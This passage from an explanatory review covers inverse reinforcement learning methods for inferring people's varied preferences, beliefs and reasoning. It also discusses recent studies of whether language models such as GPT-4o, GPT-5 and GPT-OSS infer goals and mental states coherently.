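The modeler still has to choose the number of types. In 2012, Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim avoided this by using a Dirichlet process, a prior under which any new trajectory may belong to a type not seen before. With a typical setting, if 12 trajectories belong to one type and 8 to another, the next one has a prior probability of 57% for the first type, 38% for the second and 5% for a new type. Bayes' rule then adjusts these probabilities according to how well each type explains the trajectory.

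People who want different things may still face the same limits. They may all walk around a pond because they can't cross it, not because they all dislike water. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that infers the preferences of each type of person together with a set of places that are forbidden to everyone. The method marks a place as forbidden if nobody went there and ruling it out makes the observed journeys sufficiently more probable, which happens when people would otherwise be expected to pass through it.

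The method was tested on 20 simulated journeys across a small grid. Half the travellers preferred grass and half preferred rocks, and none could cross water. The method correctly inferred both preferences and that water was forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because no traveller had happened to visit them. Its average error in identifying forbidden squares was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods.

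Modelling two types of traveller contributed little to this. When Shah and colleagues ran the same program with only one type, its error was 0.027, against 0.023 with two, and the average log probability of a journey was −203.73, against −203.70. The difference in log probability was statistically significant over 50 repetitions but very small, even though two types had produced the journeys. The program also requires the number of types as an input, and the researchers suggest using a Dirichlet process to avoid this.

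A few types may be too crude for a city of commuters who each weigh speed, cost and crowding in their own way. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in October, give each person a separate reward function but assume that everyone's choices are built from the same few components. If $\phi_k$ is a component, $W_{ik}$ is its weight for person $i$, and $a_0$ is a reference action, then

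$$\log \frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)}{\pi_i(a_0 \mid s)} = \sum_k W_{ik}\, \phi_k(s,a)$$

This lets the program predict what a commuter would do at a station she has never used. It infers her weights from her choices elsewhere, and it learns how each component matters at the station from other people's choices there. The program can then convert the components into rewards and predict how she would travel if a line closed. The slowest part of the calculation runs once per component instead of once per person, so with 128 people the method was up to 13 times as fast as one that handled each person separately. In the team's experiments, it also recovered a person's rewards more accurately for situations in which that person had not been observed. But a few components may not be enough, even if people's rewards are simple, because planning can combine the rewards in complicated ways.

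### Bus engines and tennis serves

These clustering methods attribute all differences in people's choices to their tastes, but people may also choose differently because they hold different beliefs. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1980s as part of dynamic discrete choice, the study of sequences of choices with lasting consequences. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the mathematics of dynamic discrete choice is nearly the same as that of maximum entropy IRL.

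John Rust's classic 1987 study examined Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Replacing an engine is expensive, but an old one costs more to maintain and may break down. Rust modelled this as an MDP in which the state is the engine's mileage, and used Zurcher's decisions to infer how he weighed the costs. The data contained thousands of decisions, all made by Zurcher, so Rust did not have to separate one person's preferences from another's.

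Rust still had to separate Zurcher's preferences from his beliefs. Suppose Zurcher treats running an old engine for another month as an expected loss of \$500. He would act the same way whether he thought there was a 5% chance of a breakdown costing \$10,000 or a 10% chance of one costing \$5,000.

Rust solved this by assuming that Zurcher's expectations were correct, an assumption economists call rational expectations. He estimated from the records how quickly the buses added miles, took this as what Zurcher expected, and then inferred the costs. If the records in the made-up example showed breakdowns 5% of the time, an observer who made this assumption would infer a cost of \$10,000. That would be twice the real figure if Zurcher believed the chance was 10%.

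Observers have to make some assumption like this. With 100 bands of mileage and two actions, even unlimited data on Zurcher's behaviour gives only 100 numbers, the probability of replacement in each band. Fully describing his beliefs about how mileage changes could take nearly 20,000. Rawat and Rust note that seeing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine their rewards, apart from a constant, but only if the observer already knows what that person expects in each.

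In tennis, an observer can reasonably assume that a professional player wants to win, so the reward is known and the observer can infer the player's beliefs instead. Anderson and colleagues used players' choices of serve direction to estimate how players believed each direction affected their chances of winning. Rawat and Rust report that Anderson's team concluded that distorted beliefs lead players to serve less well than they could.

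### When people think differently

The hardest kind of variation Jara-Ettinger named in 2019 is between people who share beliefs and desires but reason differently. A model can use one flawed planner for everyone to handle failings that most people share, such as those Evans and colleagues built into their planner. But an observer needs evidence about each person to tell that one is more short-sighted than another. Rawat and Rust say there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people whose reasoning is limited, or on whether their poor choices come from bad planning or false beliefs. They describe one method, from 2020, that estimates how much effort it takes someone to pay attention and what that person wants.

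Suppose three colleagues always have lunch at café A, which is nearer than café B. Ann prefers A. Ben prefers B but is too impatient to walk there. Cass also prefers B and is patient, and she knows the streets as well as the others do, but she plans only a few steps ahead, so she hasn't worked out that there is a quick way to B. An observer who watched a hundred ordinary lunches couldn't tell which colleague had which reason for going to A.

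Two changes would distinguish the three explanations. If the cafés swapped places, only Ann would walk to the farther one. If the cafés stayed where they were and someone traced the best route to B on a map, only Cass would switch to B. If each person acts as described 90% of the time, two lunches under each change would usually be enough, because two matching choices favour one explanation over another by 81 to 1. The observer needs about four choices per person, provided these three explanations are the only candidates.

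Differences in how strongly people prefer something take more data to infer. If someone picks A over B 90% of the time, she may like A much better and choose carelessly, or like it slightly better and choose carefully. More choices between A and B can't distinguish these explanations because, as with the taxi drivers, stronger preferences and greater reliability have the same effect on choices.

One way round this is to measure how she reasons in tasks where the reward is known. An experimenter could pay her for solving route-planning puzzles, estimate how reliably she finds the best route, and use that estimate to interpret her choice of café. Distinguishing someone who solves 90% of the puzzles from someone who solves 75%, with odds of 20 to 1, would take 30 to 40 puzzles per person on average. Finding out what kind of mistakes she makes would take puzzles in which short-sightedness, impatience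 and carelessness lead to different routes. The experimenter would also have to assume that she wants the money and that she plans lunch the way she plans a puzzle.

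## Language models that infer goals and beliefs

A language model can read about the student who walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building and comes back, and answer questions about what he wanted. Its developers trained it to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, which includes many explanations of why people do things. They did not give it a planner, a list of possible worlds or a rule for how people choose. If this training is enough for inferring goals and beliefs, an explicit inverse planner might be unnecessary.

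In 2023, Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models by itself, because recent ones passed false-belief tests like the story about Sally and Anne. But Tomer Ullman, who had led the study of helping and hindering, found that the models gave wrong answers after trivial changes to the stories, such as making a container transparent.

### Apples, oranges and film screenings

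Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), including Jara-Ettinger, argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that these stories are a poor test for language models. Psychologists designed them to stop children from succeeding through simple cues, but a language model may succeed because it was trained on many similar stories. The team tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o has a theory in the strict sense, meaning one causal model of how mental states produce actions.

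Such a theory should be coherent, so that beliefs, desires and costs combine systematically. It should be abstract, so that it works the same way in different settings, and consistent, so that its explanations of actions fit its predictions of them. It doesn't have to match the theory that people use.

In one setting, Muchovej and colleagues had GPT-4o predict whether John would go to a closed box next to him or a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each container held apples, oranges or both. The prompt described what was really in each container, what John believed was in them and which fruit he liked. The researchers ran all 243 combinations and recorded the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to the words "box" and "basket".

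John should cross the room to the basket only if he thinks it holds something he likes and the box holds nothing he likes. This happens in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so a program that always answered "box" would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o's answers still matched a full set of rules, covering beliefs, desires and the effort of crossing the room, better than they matched "always answer box" or other rules that left something out. This is some evidence that its answers are coherent, although the task is easy.

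The other setting has the same logic but different details. Alex is at a foreign film festival, where one screening starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each film is an action film, a romance or both, and waiting replaces walking as the drawback. If GPT-4o has an abstract theory, its answers about Alex should match its answers about John.

The researchers used Bayes' rule to test whether GPT-4o's inferences about mental states were consistent with its predictions of actions. Suppose GPT-4o gives John a 90% chance of walking to the basket if he likes only apples, 20% if he likes both fruits and 10% if he likes only oranges. If he walks to the basket, and all three desires were equally likely beforehand, the probability that he likes only apples is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1), or 75%. GPT-4o should give about the same answer when asked directly what John likes. In a more lenient test, the researchers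 gave GPT-4o the belief or desire it had inferred from an action and checked whether it then predicted that action.

The table combines the 2026 results with figures from *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same two settings.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between fruit and film answers | Correlation with its own predictions run backwards (films) | Inferences that led back to the right action (films) |
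|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.48 | – | – |
| Beliefs | 0.78 | 0.03 | 81.1% |
| Desires | 0.18 | 0.57 | 83.5% |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.13 | 88.9% |

In the fruit setting, GPT-4o's inferences did not correlate positively with those obtained by inverting its own predictions. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill doesn't come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind, and that its predictions and inferences are unrelated.

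"Unrelated" seems too strong, since the correlation for desires in the film setting was 0.57. Also, if GPT-4o's predictions followed the full set of rules, a belief or desire picked at random would pass the lenient test only about half the time, because most mental states lead to the nearer option and few lead to the farther one. GPT-4o passed more than 80% of the time with the films, well above that random baseline but below what a single causal model should achieve.

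GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs were similar in the two settings but unrelated to its own predictions. It could have produced this pattern simply by assuming that people mostly believe what is true, because the prompts stated what was really in each container or showing at each screening. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The wording of the prompts may also have lowered the correlation between the two settings. In the prompts they published in 2025, Muchovej and colleagues asked GPT-4o which container John *would* take fruit from, but which screening Alex *should* go to. Someone who knows which films are really showing could reasonably base their advice on that, whatever Alex believes. The researchers also compared GPT-4o with rules and not with people's answers, so we don't know how closely a person's judgements about fruit would match their judgements about films.

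The researchers ran their tests in November 2024 on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now an old model. They expected other models to do similarly, but their method needs the probabilities of individual words, which some companies' models did not provide.

Newer models show a similar gap on *CivWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark published in October that uses simulated worlds with many agents. It tests whether models can forecast quantities, infer agents' beliefs and traits, and predict the effects of an intervention. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities but did worse than chance at inferring agents' traits. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did worse than OpenAI's Sol at inferring beliefs and at predicting whether an intervention would raise or lower something. Most models predicted the direction of such effects better than chance, but nearly all misjudged the size so badly that assuming no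 effect would have been more accurate. Models also often got the intermediate steps wrong when their final answers were right.

### Finding the goal behind a list of actions

Goal recognition is closer to the inverse-planning experiments, because the language model has to infer what an agent is trying to achieve from its actions alone. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested four models on standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck. "Zero-shot" means the models got no training or worked examples for the task. Each prompt contained the rules, the starting position, some of the agent's actions in order and, on average, about 14 possible goals. The model had to give every goal a probability and name the most likely one, or several if they tied.

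The models were compared with a program that scores each goal by the share of its landmarks the agent has already completed. Landmarks are actions that every plan for a goal must include, such as loading a package when the goal is to deliver it by truck. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among the goals named.

| Method | Correct with 10% of actions | Correct with 50% | Correct with all actions | Goals named, 10% → all actions |
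|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% | 1.3 → 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% | 4.9 → 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% | 4.6 → 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% | 4.1 → 1.8 |

The fourth model, Qwen 3.5, often returned nothing usable and never got above 25%.

GPT-OSS, an open model that the researchers ran on their own computer, nearly matched the landmark program once it had seen every action. Its lead after seeing 10% of the actions is less impressive because it named almost five goals per problem at that stage. Of those goals, 28% were right, compared with 39% of the goals the landmark program named.

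GPT-4o used the evidence from new actions, though much less well than GPT-OSS did. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it ignored this evidence and relied on what it already expected, since its accuracy stayed at about 44%. But GPT-4o also named fewer goals as it saw more actions. Random guessing would have included the right goal about 28% of the time with 4.1 guesses and 13% with 1.8, so GPT-4o's accuracy should have fallen if it had learned nothing from the extra actions.

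GPT-OSS also generated much more text per problem, roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with about 900 for GPT-4o and 1,200 for GPT-5.4. The prompt asked for the probabilities before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason before it answers had no chance to work through the actions first. Gusmão and colleagues chose this order to keep the explanation from influencing the probabilities, and they leave the opposite order to future work. Until someone tests it, we can't tell how much of the difference between the models comes from their ability to use evidence and how much from reasoning before answering.

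GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its probabilities. In one problem, it wrote that no goal on the list mentioned a certain block, when several did. In another, it identified the block that mattered but gave probabilities that didn't reflect its importance. This mismatch resembles the one between its predictions and inferences about John and Alex. Some mistakes occurred because the prompt didn't mention that actions might be missing. Some sequences therefore looked impossible, and the models handled them in different ways.

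### Games against a thinking opponent

In all these tests, the language model is an onlooker. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made it a player that could earn points only by predicting an opponent. In their inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking otherwise. The employer was a program that learned from the employee's choices and also accounted for what the employee expected it to do.

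Over 150 rounds, the 67 human participants earned about 27 points per round. GPT-5 earned 26.6, which was not significantly different. GPT-4.1 earned 18.5, but 27.8 when the researchers asked it to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

The improvement could mean that prompting a model to think about another mind makes it better at doing so, but the request may also have helped by making the models less predictable, whether or not they understood the employer. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were significantly worse than a coin toss. Without the extra request, GPT-4.1 shirked in about 95% of rounds and hardly ever switched, which made it easy for the employer to predict. Across the eight groups of people and models, those that switched more often earned more.

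The researchers also used a version of rock-paper-scissors with three opponents. The first did not reason about the player, the second tried to predict the player, and the third also considered the player's predictions about it. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. It did slightly better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse.

The task was harder for people, though, because they had to remember past rounds and choose within three or four seconds, while the models had no time limit and saw a record of the last ten rounds before every choice. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record would have made the comparison fairer. The opponents were all programs, so GPT-5 could have beaten them by finding regularities in their moves without attributing any beliefs to them.

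To study how the players made their choices, the researchers fitted several models of decision-making to those choices. In the inspection game, the same model best fitted both people and GPT-5. In that model, a player tracks the opponent's choices and also considers how their own choices change what the opponent expects. But in simulations of GPT-5, the fitted model switched in 43% of rounds, whereas GPT-5 itself switched in 53%. The model therefore describes GPT-5's behavior only approximately.

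In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models learn what a particular player is like. They used the Social Prediction Game, in which an observer predicts the choices of players with motives such as greed or a dislike of risk. Brown University's *Study reveals how humans learn hidden motives to achieve accurate social prediction* describes the experiment behind the game and explains that motives are worth learning because they stay the same even when a person's behaviour changes with the situation.

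The best language models predicted players' choices almost as accurately as people did, but unlike people, they did not improve over the rounds. They also failed to apply what they had seen of a player to a second game. Their accuracy must therefore have come mostly from a good prior, in the Bayesian sense, about how people play, which they hardly updated. Such a prior is enough for guessing what a stranger will do, but without updating it, a model can't distinguish a greedy player from a cautious one even after twenty rounds.

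### Guesses from a language model, arithmetic from Bayes' rule

An inverse planner updates its probabilities correctly, but someone must first describe the world and list the possible goals. A language model can suggest goals for almost any situation, but its answers may be inconsistent with one another. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) combines the two. The language model proposes hypotheses about what someone wants and believes, and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. A separate program then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.

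Suppose a woman opens the fridge, closes it and picks up her car keys. The language model might generate three hypotheses: she wanted milk and thought there was some, she wanted a snack, or she was writing a shopping list. Suppose it estimates the chance that she would open the fridge at 80%, 50% and 60% under these hypotheses, respectively, and the chance that she would then pick up her keys at 60%, 10% and 30%. Multiplying the two estimates for each hypothesis gives 0.48, 0.05 and 0.18. With equal priors, the probability that she wanted milk is 0.48/0.71, or 68%. The probability is 25% for the shopping list and 7% for the snack.

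This guarantees the consistency that GPT-4o lacked, because the program uses the same estimates to predict and explain actions. But the estimates can still be wrong. If the language model's estimate of the likelihood of each of five actions under one hypothesis is twice what it should be, the odds of that hypothesis come out 32 times too high. And if the woman had really opened the fridge to check whether the light worked, but the language model never proposed that goal, the program couldn't infer it from any amount of evidence.

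Using Bayes' rule also doesn't make the language model's judgments more abstract. If the model judges walking and waiting differently, as GPT-4o seemed to, those differences will carry over into the inferences. One remedy, which Ying and colleagues used in their study of sentences about belief, is to compute the likelihoods with a planner and use the language model only where language is involved. This works only if someone has already specified the environment for the planner, including the maze, keys and doors.

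Another hybrid uses a language model to judge how likely a person's actions are under each combination of goal and belief. It was introduced in 2024 with MMToM-QA, a set of questions about people looking for things at home, based on video and text. AutoToM, from 2025, also has the language model choose which mental states to include, so nobody has to design a new model for each question. Chen and colleagues similarly had a language model suggest and score alternatives to sharing a hot dog.

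### Simulating what someone will do next

Fei and Zhao (2026) argue in *Mental World Modeling* that AI systems that simulate the world should also simulate what the people in it believe, want and feel. Their argument uses a version of the Sally–Anne story in which someone moves a woman's mug while she looks away. The idea of a mental world model is older than their paper, and *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) credits the formal definition to Fung and colleagues.

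Fei and Zhao's system, MENTIS, uses a language model for every step except the last. The model first lists the physical facts of a scene and everyone's mental states. It then works out what the person in question can see and know, and splits each possible action into a movement and its meaning, such as pointing at the kitchen and misleading a friend. Next, it predicts how each action would change the physical scene and people's minds, and scores the results for plausibility, fit with the person's beliefs and goals, and social appropriateness. A fixed rule then picks the action with the highest score.

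MENTIS was tested on 448 scenes presented as text, pictures or video. For each scene, the system had to choose a person's most likely next action from six options. The table shows average scores out of 100 for eight language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Options only, without the scene | 31.3 |
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Reasoning step by step | 74.6 |
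| Six attempts at reasoning, with a majority vote | 77.9 |
| Listing physical and mental states, then answering | 82.6 |
| Full MENTIS | 87.9 |
| MENTIS without mental states | 75.8 |
| People | 98.5 |

MENTIS helped all eight models, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.7 with it. Sol's gain over answering directly was largest in scenes about relations between people (26.4 points) and smallest in scenes about objects and resources (14.0). We should expect this pattern if describing mental states accounts for some of the gain.

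The scores don't establish Fei and Zhao's stronger claim that explicit mental modelling is necessary for predicting human decisions. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Sol's score from 69.6 to 79.2, and MENTIS improved stronger models less than weaker ones, adding 21.1 points for Sol and 28.0 for GPT-4.1. A future model might do well without explicit mental modelling. Fei and Zhao argue that extra computation doesn't explain the gain, since voting over six attempts still scored ten points lower than MENTIS. But MENTIS predicts twelve outcomes for every question, a physical and a mental one for each option, so it did more work than the voting method.

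MENTIS also covers only half of what an inverse planner does. It reasons forwards, from a scene and the mental states in it to the next action, and doesn't apply Bayes' rule to a series of actions to infer what someone wanted. Its main weakness is the forward simulation. Replacing Sol's intermediate results with correct ones raised the score from 90.7 to 97.0, and correcting the predicted effects of actions produced the largest gain of any single step.

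### Useful answers or a causal model

Someone who wants a helpful machine could reasonably care only about success on varied tasks. Language models can handle scenarios about hot dogs, film festivals and office politics, whereas each inverse planner in the earlier experiments needed a carefully described environment of its own. GPT-OSS came within two percentage points of a specialised program when it was given all the actions, and GPT-5 outperformed people at a prediction game.

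People might not pass a strict consistency test either. The participants in Ying and colleagues' study seemed to depart from orthodox Bayesian reasoning when they judged sentences with "or", yet we credit them with a theory of mind.

The case for a causal model is that it should work in new situations. Muchovej and colleagues argue that if a language model had a real theory of mind, we could trust its judgements far from its training data. A causal model breaks a situation into parts that someone can change one at a time. If someone tells John that the basket is empty, the model changes that one belief and plans again. A system that relies on resemblance to familiar stories may manage this when the story is familiar and fail when it isn't, and its score on ordinary questions won't show whether it can handle unfamiliar ones. In *CivWorldBench*, AI agents' performance was more closely related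 to inferring beliefs and predicting interventions than to forecasting alone, which suggests that the difference matters in practice.

The two positions are closer than they look. If a language model kept succeeding in truly unfamiliar situations, its success would be hard to explain unless it had learned something like a causal model, even though nobody had built one in. Behaviour alone may not show whether it has. Sohail and colleagues cite studies of open models that found patterns of internal activity corresponding to the ability to represent another person's perspective. A stronger test would alter such a pattern and check whether the language model's predictions and explanations of a person's actions change together, as they should if both depend on the same model of that person.

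Even a successful language model would not replace inverse planning in psychology. When Baker and colleagues removed the penalty for walking from their food-truck model, its judgements about beliefs went wrong, and they learned something about what observers assume. A language model has learned from people's explanations of each other, so we should expect it to agree with them however they reach their judgements. Its agreement is therefore weaker evidence about how people reason than the same agreement from a planner that was not trained on human writing.
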